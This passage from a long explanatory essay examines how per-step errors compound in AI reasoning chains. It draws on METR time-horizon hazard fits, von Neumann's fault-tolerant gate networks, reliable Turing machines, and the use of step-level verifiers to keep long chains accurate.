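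The formula fitted almost all the results from eight tasks, three reasoning models and 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced the model to follow a fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. The fit doesn't establish the mechanism, because a version of the formula that assumes the noise adds up differently did about as well.

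A further test does support the idea of misdirected attention. Raju and Netrapalli rewrote multiplication as a problem about polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with this prompt than the larger Pro model did with an ordinary one.

They also point out that reasoning in text provides a simple form of error correction. A model has to choose one exact token at each step, so an internal disturbance too small to change that choice isn't carried into the next step. This may explain why short tasks are so reliable.

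### A ceiling of 19 to 31 steps?

*The Deterministic Horizon* makes the stronger claim that the structure of transformers limits how many exact steps they can follow. Its main test uses puzzles in which a model must turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring items. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. If the error rate per step were constant, 78% at depth 10 would imply 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50, so accuracy fell faster than the compounding formula predicts.

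The paper explains this with an error rate that rises in a straight line. For GPT-4o it fits a rate of 2% at the start plus 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives

P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)).

This bound falls to 50% at about 22 steps. Across twelve models, measured accuracy fell to 50% at depths of 19 to 31. When the models could use an exact solver, they solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, compared with 17% to 42% without one.

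One suggested explanation for the rise in errors is that attention spreads out as the text grows, which may make it harder for the model to retrieve the current state of the list. However, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the formula requires, and the paper has no measurements for the rest. The evidence that training can't help comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, which improved by 0.9 percentage points after fine-tuning on 5,000 solutions.

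A separate paper from May 2026, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, goes further and describes the limit as "architectural, not trained". It gives the same range of 19 to 31 steps but defines the horizon differently, as the depth up to which each step's error rate stays below 50%. The two definitions can't give the same number. With the rates fitted to GPT-4o, the error rate is about 4% at step 22 and would not reach 50% until step 480.

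The running-total results make it hard to treat 31 as a general limit on exact steps. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 50% accuracy at depth 29 on the swapping puzzles, yet it added more than 100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 managed over 2,000. Keeping a running total also fits the paper's description of the tasks it covers, in which a model has to keep one exact state through a series of operations. A limit on one unbroken chain also need not limit a whole system. Another team completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves by combining many short model calls with voting.

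To solve these puzzles, a model has to find the swaps as well as apply them, whereas Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan. The model stopped too early in 21% of the failed attempts and got stuck in a loop in 11%, and neither failure is simply a mistake in recording the state. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, and the paper treats their horizons as lower bounds. The results are good evidence that the tested models' accuracy on these puzzles fell faster than it would with a constant error rate, but they don't show a fixed limit of 31 steps.

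### Half-lives for whole tasks

Most useful work doesn't divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a human time for each task, has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

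Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard rate as a simple explanation for these curves. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. At a constant rate, success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same compounding formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

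If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which was close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a series of subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

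Humans did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing failed subtasks, or that the result could come from combining data from people of different ability.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind in February 2026. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had refitted METR's data the month before with a Weibull distribution. This is a standard curve for lifetimes, in which the chance of surviving to length t is

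S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines whether the hazard rises (k > 1), stays constant (k = 1) or falls (k < 1). Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord puts most AI agents at about 0.6 and humans at about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the length doubles.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
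|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. Newer models have improved almost entirely through λ, while k has barely changed. Agents are therefore less likely to fail at a task of any given length, but their success rates still fall more steeply than humans' on long tasks.

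### Easy and hard tasks

It is tempting to conclude that agents correct themselves, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard with no correction at all. Suppose that half of all tasks have a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a rate of 1.0 per hour. Both rates are constant, and every error is fatal. The average success rate on tasks of length t hours is then

S(t) = ½e^(−0.1t) + ½e^(−t).

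The agent completes 64% of one-hour tasks, 31% of five-hour tasks and 18% of ten-hour tasks. The implied hazard starts at 0.55 per hour, falls to 0.36 after one hour and reaches 0.11 after five. By then, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the success rates at half an hour and ten hours has a shape parameter k of about 0.64, close to the figure for real AI agents.

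Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It applies to people as well, perhaps more strongly, because the human curve mixes workers of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. The gap between 0.6 and 0.37 may therefore reflect better self-correction by humans, a more varied group of humans, or both. Raju and Netrapalli's noise model also has a falling hazard at long lengths, without any recovery.

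Repeating the same tasks many times would help distinguish these explanations. In the example, an agent would complete about 61% of its attempts at an easy five-hour task and fewer than 1% at a hard one. If the tasks were equally hard and the curve flattened because of recovery, the agent would complete about 31% of its attempts at each. A stronger test would lengthen a task without making any part of it harder, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

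Using human time as the measure of length also has a further problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above and below this range, difficulty did rise roughly steadily. A success curve that is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes has a very low hazard there, but this may reflect which tasks are in the collection more than anything an agent does during a task.

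### Time horizons in 2026

METR's horizons have grown quickly despite these problems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes. If the hazard is constant, the failure rate fell from about 0.70 per hour of human work for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if it isn't constant, the error rate has changed far more between model generations than the pessimistic compounding argument would suggest.

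The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks in the test were still too hard for the model. METR (2026) had expanded the test in January from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) noted in March that none took more than 30 hours.

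The human times are also uncertain, because some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's latest update, on November 20, 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where the work called for judgement, and METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed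 evaluations useful. Results from automatically scored tasks may therefore be a poor guide to error rates in work where nobody can quickly tell whether a step was right.

### Failures on short tasks

A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, and the choice of curve matters much more at higher success rates. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 37 seconds. Ord notes that the log-logistic, the type of curve METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He therefore considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

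More data on very easy tasks would narrow this down, and Google DeepMind published some on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants. The best result on the stricter score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

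The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so lack of ability doesn't explain these failures. But 2% to 4% isn't an estimate of ε for ordinary reasoning, because the test over-represents questions that models find hard. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with questions about text and symbols.

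## When unreliable parts can give reliable results

Even the best models occasionally get elementary questions wrong, so a chain of thousands of steps will probably contain some errors. Computer engineers had a similar problem in the 1940s and 1950s, when machines used thousands of vacuum tubes and any of them could misfire. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first general answer in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He showed that a machine can be much more reliable than its parts, provided that the parts are good enough and the machine keeps correcting itself as it runs.

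### A signal that fades

Von Neumann's machine is a network of gates. A gate takes one or more signals, each 0 or 1, and produces another. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Each gate gives the opposite of its correct output with probability ε, independently of the other gates. ε corresponds to the per-step error rate in a chain of reasoning.

Suppose the machine only has to store a single bit, by passing it through one gate after another. The bit then follows the two-state model of a reasoning chain, with the recovery rate r equal to ε because a second flip undoes the first. At ε = 1%, the output after 1,000 gates is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann described such an output as irrelevant rather than incorrect. It no longer depends on the input, whereas an output that was always wrong could be reversed to give the right bit.

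### Voting with a gate that can fail

Von Neumann's remedy was to keep several copies of each signal and pass them through a majority gate, which outputs the value shared by at least two of its three inputs. The gate is built from the same unreliable parts, so it also fails with probability ε.

Let p be the probability that a copy is wrong, and suppose that the copies go wrong independently. The probability that exactly two of the three are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the probability that all three are wrong is p³. Together these come to 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the majority was wrong and the gate worked, or if the majority was right and the gate failed. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability:

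p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If ε is 1% and the copies start out wrong 20% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 11.2%. The next four rounds reduce it to 4.4%, 1.6%, 1.07% and 1.03%, and it stays there however many rounds follow. If the copies start out perfect, their error rises to the same 1.03%. Voting can't bring the error below 1%, because the last gate can still fail.

To find where the error settles, one sets p′ = p. One solution is always p = ½, at which the information is gone. The other useful one is

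p = ½ (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))),

which is roughly ε + 3ε² when ε is small. It exists only if ε is below 1/6. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short proof of this limit, and there is also an intuitive reason for it. When the copies are barely better than chance, a vote among three multiplies their small advantage by 1.5. The gate's own noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which means ε < 1/6.

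| Error rate of each gate (ε) | Error after 100 gates in a row, no voting | Error after 100 layers of majority gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.1003% |
| 1% | 43% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |

Mozeika, Saad and Raymond (2018), in *Computing with Noise*, treat the change at 1/6 as a phase transition. Below this threshold, one bit can be preserved through any number of layers, while above it the error approaches one half exponentially fast. They also note that functions needing fewer layers can tolerate noisier gates. At ε = 20%, which is above the threshold, the error is 26% after two layers and 42% after ten. Good results on short problems therefore don't show that a system is below its threshold.

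### Correcting during the computation

The position of the votes matters a great deal. Suppose a machine sends the same bit down several separate lines of 100 gates, where each gate has a 1% error rate, and takes a single vote at the end. Each line is wrong 43% of the time. Getting the error down to 1% would take about 300 lines, even with a perfect vote counter. With 200 gates per line, it would take about 17,000. The number of lines needed grows exponentially with their length, because the output of a long line is almost independent of its input.

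Computing is harder than remembering a bit, because a gate that combines different signals can give a wrong output if any one of them is wrong. If the gate fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability p, von Neumann's bound on the output error is ε + 3p, compared with about ε + 3p² for a vote among three copies of the same signal. Errors therefore grow at each computing stage, and the machine has to reduce them before the next one. Von Neumann's first complete construction required ε below 0.73%, far stricter than the limit of 1/6 for remembering a bit.

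That construction also required an impractical number of gates. The three inputs to a majority gate must fail independently, so each needs its own copy of the entire circuit before it, and the number of gates roughly triples with each level of depth. For a computation 160 levels deep, von Neumann calculated about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, somewhat more than the number of electrons the universe was thought to contain.

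His second construction, multiplexing, avoids this by sending every signal down a bundle of N lines. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its lines carry a 1, as a 0 if at most 7% do, and as a malfunction otherwise. A computing stage first performs the operation line by line, which tends to increase the share of wrong lines. A "restoring organ" then shuffles the lines and combines them in small groups. If its majority gates worked perfectly, a bundle that entered with 21% of its lines wrong would leave with about 12% wrong.

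The shuffling is meant to keep errors independent. Without it, incorrect lines from the same gate could end up in the same vote and outnumber the correct ones. Von Neumann warned that in a network with feedback, a machine might then store its errors and keep repeating them. A model can similarly perpetuate an error by copying a wrong total from its own earlier text.

### What reliability costs

Multiplexing works only if ε is below about 1.07%. At ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines malfunctions in only a few operations per ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need 14,000 lines per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles that large were impractical in 1952, but making them 25% larger would have made the machine 1,600 times more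 reliable.

Using unreliable gates generally increases the number of gates by a factor proportional to log(N/δ), where N is the number of gates a perfect network would have and δ is the allowed probability that the whole result is wrong. In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024) credit von Neumann with the argument and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making it rigorous.

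The number of attempts needed per step to keep a process reliable can grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. Suppose that a process makes several independent attempts at each step, each with a 1% error rate, and continues from the majority result. Suppose also that the vote count is always correct, but that a wrong majority at any step ruins everything after it. With three attempts per step, a process of 1,000 steps fails 26% of the time. With five attempts, it fails 1% of the time. A process of a million steps needs only nine attempts per step to fail about 1% of the time, so making the process a thousand times longer less than doubles the work per step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves the same logarithmic growth for a chain of language-model calls, assuming that repeated calls are independent and that the right result is more likely than any single wrong one.

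Digital hardware later became so reliable that engineers largely set von Neumann's problem aside, according to *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026). The paper revisits the problem by training language models to tolerate faulty arithmetic on low-energy chips. A reasoning error is a different kind of fault, since a model can write that 3 + 4 = 6 even on flawless hardware.

### The exact thresholds

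Von Neumann's figures show what his own designs could tolerate. Later researchers looked for the highest error rate that any design could tolerate. They found exact answers for formulas, which are networks where each gate's output goes to at most one other gate, so a formula has to recompute an intermediate result every time it uses it.

For gates with three inputs, Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved in 1991 that the limit is exactly 1/6. No choice of three-input gates does better. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, a paper with the same title, considered two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. Their limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Evans and Schulman found the limit for gates with any odd number of inputs k:

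β = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. This gives 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five, 29.7% for nine and 43.8% for 101. With enough inputs, gates that are only slightly better than chance are good enough.

In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the error stays below some fixed level under one half for every function, however deep the network. Oestereich and Galvão (2018) point out in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* that repeating the whole computation and taking a vote then lowers the error exponentially with the number of repeats.

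*Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) reports that much less is known about circuits that can reuse results. Evans and Schulman proved that reliable computation with k-input gates is impossible when the gate error rate is above ½ − 1/(2√k), which is 21.1% for three-input gates. Since formulas are a kind of circuit, the true limit for three-input gates lies between the formula limit of 16.7% and 21.1%.

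The gates that correct errors have to be more reliable than the ones that compute. In the scheme that Oestereich and Galvão review, computing stages alternate with correcting stages. With three-input gates, the majority gates that do the correcting must fail less than 1/6 of the time, but the computing gates can have any error rate below one half. If this carries over to reasoning, a mediocre solver with a good checker may outperform a good solver with a mediocre checker. *Odds Law* (2026) proposes a threshold theorem of this kind for problem-solving, with verifier quality in place of gate quality.

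### Messages and computations

Claude Shannon had already shown in 1948 how to send a message reliably over a noisy line. The sender adds redundant symbols according to a code, and the receiver uses the redundancy to recover the original after the line has corrupted some of the symbols. If the line flips 0.5% of digits, adding about 5% more digits is enough in principle to make errors in a long message as rare as one likes. Von Neumann's computer, with the same error rate in its gates, needed 14,000 lines in place of each single line.

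Much of the difference between the theories of communication and computation comes from their assumptions. Shannon assumed that the message stays the same while it travels and that the sender's and receiver's equipment works perfectly. In a computation, the data change at every step, so the redundancy has to survive each operation, and the decoding equipment is itself faulty. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* accordingly describes correcting errors in communication as the easier problem and tries to reduce correcting errors in computation to it.

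This distinction matters for chains of thought because the errors come from the model's reasoning, not from storing the text. Ordinary hardware keeps every token exactly as the model wrote it. An error-correcting code could protect the line "16 − 6 = 10" perfectly without correcting the model's mistake in writing it.

### One processor and a long tape

An AI writes a chain of thought one token at a time, so the process is closer to a Turing machine than to von Neumann's networks, in which many gates work at once. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with one active part, a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules.

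Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation with unreliable components "must use massive parallelism", because stored information decays and needs active maintenance. A Turing machine with a single head can't provide that maintenance, because the head can repair only the cell in front of it. If the tape has a million cells and each has a 0.01% chance of being corrupted at every step, about 100 cells go bad per step, and that number grows with the length of the tape.

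*A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) therefore limits faults to the machine's head. The head may write the wrong symbol, enter the wrong internal state or move the wrong way, but tape cells that it isn't visiting keep their contents. The problem is still difficult because a run of several faults, although rare, can leave the head in the middle of a long stretch of misleading symbols.

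Their machine stores each symbol of the original computation in a block of cells. For each step, the head decodes the relevant blocks and carries out the main work three times, recording each result separately. It changes the stored data only after a majority vote among the three results. The head also keeps track of its place in the block and in the procedure, and it makes frequent short zigzags to check for inconsistencies before it has gone far in the wrong direction.

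This handles short, isolated bursts of faults. For longer bursts, the machine simulates a second machine with the same program, which simulates a third, and so on. Each level handles longer and rarer bursts than the one below. After a large burst, the lower levels restore only the block structure, so that a higher level can continue and recover the lost information.

If the fault rate ε is low enough, the machine gives the right output with a failure probability proportional to ε, however long the computation. A computation that would take t steps without faults takes about t × (log t)^(α log log t) steps on this machine, where α is a constant. This grows faster than t times any fixed power of log t, but eventually more slowly than t^1.01, so the overhead is acceptable if the number of steps may grow slightly faster than t. The theorem guarantees that some fixed ε above zero is low enough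 but doesn't give its value, so it can't be used to determine whether a real system qualifies. It does show that long serial processes don't inevitably accumulate errors.

A reasoning model resembles this weaker version more than the hopeless one. Its context, like the tape, doesn't decay, and the faults happen when the model reads and writes. But the head can erase a bad symbol, while a wrong line written by the model normally stays in its context.

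### Errors that agree with their neighbours

A correction rule can also fail because it uses only nearby information. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes a row of cells that all start at 0. At every tick, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, with a small chance of error. This rule fails to preserve the 0s at any error rate above zero, even though it seems sensible.

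Random errors eventually produce a block of, say, ten wrong cells. Every cell inside the block matches its neighbours, so the rule can make corrections only at the two ends, which drift randomly back and forth. The average time for the block to disappear is infinite, and other blocks form in the meantime.

Andrei Toom invented a rule that works on a flat grid. Each cell takes the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east, which makes any cluster of errors shrink steadily from one side. Simulations suggest that the rule can withstand an error rate of about 6%. Gács has also designed rows of cells that preserve information, but they need an elaborate hierarchy much like that of the reliable Turing machine.

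A chain of thought can contain the same kind of block. In the egg problem, the lines after the false 6 are consistent with it and with each other, so they will all pass a check that compares each line only with the one before it.

### Six conditions

These results depend on conditions that have fairly clear counterparts in a reasoning chain:

- Faults must be nearly independent, so separate attempts at a step, or a step and its check, should rarely go wrong for the same reason.
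- The error rate must be below the threshold, so each round of checking has to remove errors faster than new steps add them.
- Correction must happen at every stage, so a chain needs to check intermediate results before building on them, as well as the final answer.
- The machine must be able to copy and compare its states, so there has to be a way to start several attempts from the same point and tell whether they reached the same result.
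- The corrector may fail, but not systematically, so a verifier can miss any given error now and then but can't have a blind spot that it misses every time.
- The instructions must stay intact, so the question, the rules and the checking procedure can't drift as the chain grows.

The first condition allows faults to depend on one another. Çapuni and Gács require only that, for any k chosen steps, the probability that all k are faulty is at most ε^k. A chain can meet this requirement even if errors become more likely after an earlier error, as they did in the list-swapping puzzles. If a model's error rate is 1% after correct steps and never more than 3% after mistakes, ε can be set to 3%. But if the rate keeps rising with length, no fixed ε will bound it, and the chain has to be divided or restarted.

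The condition does exclude errors with a common cause. With ε = 1%, two particular steps may both fail in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. If a misreading of the question spoils both steps in 1% of runs, they fail together 100 times as often as the condition allows. Attempts sampled at random from one frozen model do differ, so *Cognitive Cells* (2026) overstates their correlation when it calls copies of such a model "a maximally correlated ensemble". But these attempts can easily share a misreading, and adding more of them then achieves little.

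Language models partly meet the last condition by design. Çapuni and Gács build the program into the head's table of rules, where faults can't reach it. A model's weights likewise don't change while it reasons, and the user's question stays in the context word for word. The plan is more exposed to errors, because the model usually writes it as part of the chain. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan in the running-total task, which may be one reason some of the models got so far.

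### Where the analogy is loose

A gate has one correct output for any given inputs, so working copies of it always agree, but a reasoning step usually has more than one correct result. In the egg problem, one attempt might begin with 3 + 4 = 7, another with 16 − 3 = 13 and a third with 3 + 4 = 6. The first two are correct, but all three differ, so a vote produces no majority. This can be avoided by making each step so narrow that it has only one right result, such as the next move in a Towers of Hanoi solution, but that is much harder for a step like "find a useful lemma".

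Redundancy also can't correct a wrong plan, because a wrong plan isn't a random fault. Von Neumann's procedure starts with a network that would compute the right function if its parts were perfect, then protects that network against failures. If the network is designed to compute the wrong function, redundancy makes it give the wrong answer reliably. The same applies to a model whose plan leaves out subtracting the eggs used for baking. Fault-tolerance theory is therefore a better guide to carrying out a plan than to finding one, although checking a plan against the question could catch some bad ones.

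Von Neumann called a constant ε unrealistic, because a part's failure rate could depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings, and could differ from one part to another. The same is true of reasoning steps. The thresholds also apply to particular kinds of gates, so a 10% error rate per step does not show that a model is safe, even though 10% is less than 1/6.

Reasoning models have some advantages over logic gates. A binary gate has only one possible wrong output, while a reasoning step has many. If wrong results are scattered evenly, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Tan and colleagues show that with q possible symbols and gates with very many inputs, the tolerable error rate approaches (q − 1)/q, which is 50% for two symbols and 90% for ten. This assumes that all wrong symbols are equally likely, so it would not hold if a model were prone to one particular mistake.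 They also show that using an extra symbol to signal errors allows two-input gates to compute reliably at error rates up to 1/6 (about 17%), compared with 8.9% for ordinary NAND gates. A model may help later steps in the same way by marking a result as doubtful.

The corrector can also be much more reliable than the parts it corrects. Von Neumann had to build his from the same faulty gates, but an ordinary program can count votes practically without error, and a proof checker hardly ever accepts an invalid proof. If the majority gate never fails and its three inputs are each wrong independently with probability p, its output is wrong with probability p′ = 3p² − 2p³. When p is below one half, repeated voting brings the error rate towards zero, as long as the errors remain independent.

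## Checking a step before building on it

The most direct way to use a reliable verifier is to have it check each step before the model builds on it. If the verifier rejects a step, the model discards it and tries again from the same point. How far this loop can extend a chain depends mostly on how often the verifier accepts a wrong step.

### What a check does to the error rate

Suppose that a proposed step is wrong with probability ε, and that the verifier accepts a share f of wrong steps and a share t of right ones. A proposal is then both wrong and accepted with probability εf, and both right and accepted with probability (1 − ε)t. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

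a = εf / (εf + (1 − ε)t).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the ratio of wrong steps to right ones:

a / (1 − a) = ε / (1 − ε) × f / t.

A check multiplies the odds of an error by f/t, so this ratio is all that matters for accuracy.

If a model gets 5% of steps wrong, and a verifier accepts 30% of wrong steps and 95% of right ones, then 1.6% of the accepted steps are wrong. This raises the chance of a flawless 100-step chain from 0.6% to about 19%, and the model needs only about 109 attempts on average to get 100 steps accepted. For a 90% chance of a flawless chain, the verifier would have to accept fewer than about 2% of wrong steps.

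| Wrong steps accepted (f) | Right steps accepted (t) | Error among accepted steps (a) | Flawless chains of 100 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 30% | 95% | 1.6% | 19% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 100% | 1.6% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 95% | 0.8% | 44% | 1.1 |
| 1.9% | 95% | 0.1% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 90% | 2.1 |

Accepting every right step hardly improves the success rate, while accepting half as many wrong steps more than doubles it. A verifier that rejects half of all right steps can still support a reliable chain if it accepts only 1% of wrong ones, because each wrong rejection only means one more attempt. This assumes that the verifier might accept the same step if the model proposes it again, or that the model can find another right step. If neither is true, the chain stops at the rejected step.

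The table also assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose 90 of the 100 steps are trivial and the model gets each of the other ten wrong half the time. The average error rate is still 5%, but each hard step has a 24% chance of error even after the first verifier in the table checks it, so only 6% of chains are free of errors.

### Retries keep a chain moving

The formula for a doesn't contain the number of attempts. A theorem from October 2026, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, works out the consequences. Let ρ be the highest chance, at any correct point in the chain, that the verifier rejects a proposal, and let R be the number of attempts allowed per step. If all R attempts fail the check, the run ends. Then

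P(all N accepted steps are right) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − a)]^N.

The first factor is the chance of not getting stuck at a step, and the second is the chance that an accepted step is right. Raising R brings the first factor close to 1 but doesn't change the second. In the worked example, the verifier rejects about 8% of proposals. A 100-step run gets stuck about 5.5% of the time with three attempts per step, and about 0.04% of the time with five. But no more than 19% of runs are flawless, however many attempts the model gets.

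For a limited number of attempts to guarantee a failure rate below δ, the error among accepted steps has to satisfy

a < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N),

which is roughly δ/N when δ is small. A chain ten times as long therefore needs accepted steps that are ten times as accurate. With the same model as before, 90% success requires f to be below 1.9% for 100 steps, 0.19% for 1,000 and 0.019% for 10,000.

If a verifier is that accurate and still accepts a fixed share of correct steps, the loop needs a manageable number of attempts. As with voting at every step, the limit on attempts per step has to grow only with the logarithm of N, and the expected total grows in proportion to N. In one example from the paper, a 100-step task allows up to 12 attempts per step, the verifier rejects half of all proposals, and 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong. The run succeeds more than 95% of the time and uses fewer than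 200 attempts on average, out of a possible 1,200.

The difficult part is reaching the required accuracy. One could run several checks on each step and accept the step only if it passes them all. Six independent checks, each with f = 30% and t = 95%, would be enough for a 1,000-step chain to succeed about 95% of the time. But if all six checks miss the same kinds of error, they catch no more of those errors than one check would.

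The theorem's guarantee is for the worst case, in which an accepted error is permanent. If chains can recover later, *a* doesn't have to shrink as 1/*N*. In the two-state model with *a* = 1.6% in place of *ε*, a recovery rate of 1% per step raises success after 100 steps from 19% to 42%, and success eventually levels off at about 38%. As the egg problem showed, a check that compares each step only with earlier ones won't provide this recovery.

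### Experiments on reusing results

The same paper reports experiments with eight reasoning models, but none of the experiments uses the loop in the theorem. In one, the models received pairs of mathematics problems and had to solve both in a single attempt. On average, they did so 8.2% of the time when given one attempt. With the largest number of attempts (128 for most models), at least one attempt solved both problems 33.3% of the time.

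In another experiment, four DeepSeek models solved the first problem before starting the second. They solved the second 36.2% of the time without any material from the first, 57.2% with its answer and 58.3% with its answer and reasoning. The second problem didn't depend on the first, so the improvement doesn't show that reusing results helps. The prompts also gave different instructions, which may account for the improvement.

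Testing the theorem would require a long chain of dependent steps, with a check on each step and a rule to stop when the attempts run out. These experiments had only two stages, checked or compared whole answers, and sometimes continued when no answer had passed the selection rule.

A third experiment, on arithmetic, does show when retrying is useful. A small DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt, and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, even with 32 attempts at each. Retrying can make up for unreliability only if the model sometimes produces a correct step for the verifier to accept.

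### Learning to verify

For most kinds of reasoning, no program can judge a step, so developers train a model to do it. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one. The proof requires only that the generator has at least some fixed chance α of producing a correct next step whenever all previous steps are correct. If α is 10%, a generator working alone may complete a 20-step solution only once in 10²⁰ attempts. With a perfect verifier, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 in total.

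Their system tries each step a limited number of times and outputs "I don't know" if the verifier rejects every attempt. The generator can also be a set of models, as long as at each step at least one of them has a sufficient chance of getting it right. One model might handle the calculus in a solution and another the geometry.

In this system, only wrong acceptances lead to a wrong solution, while wrong rejections mostly lead to extra attempts or an "I don't know". This is why Balcan and colleagues give wrong acceptances more weight.

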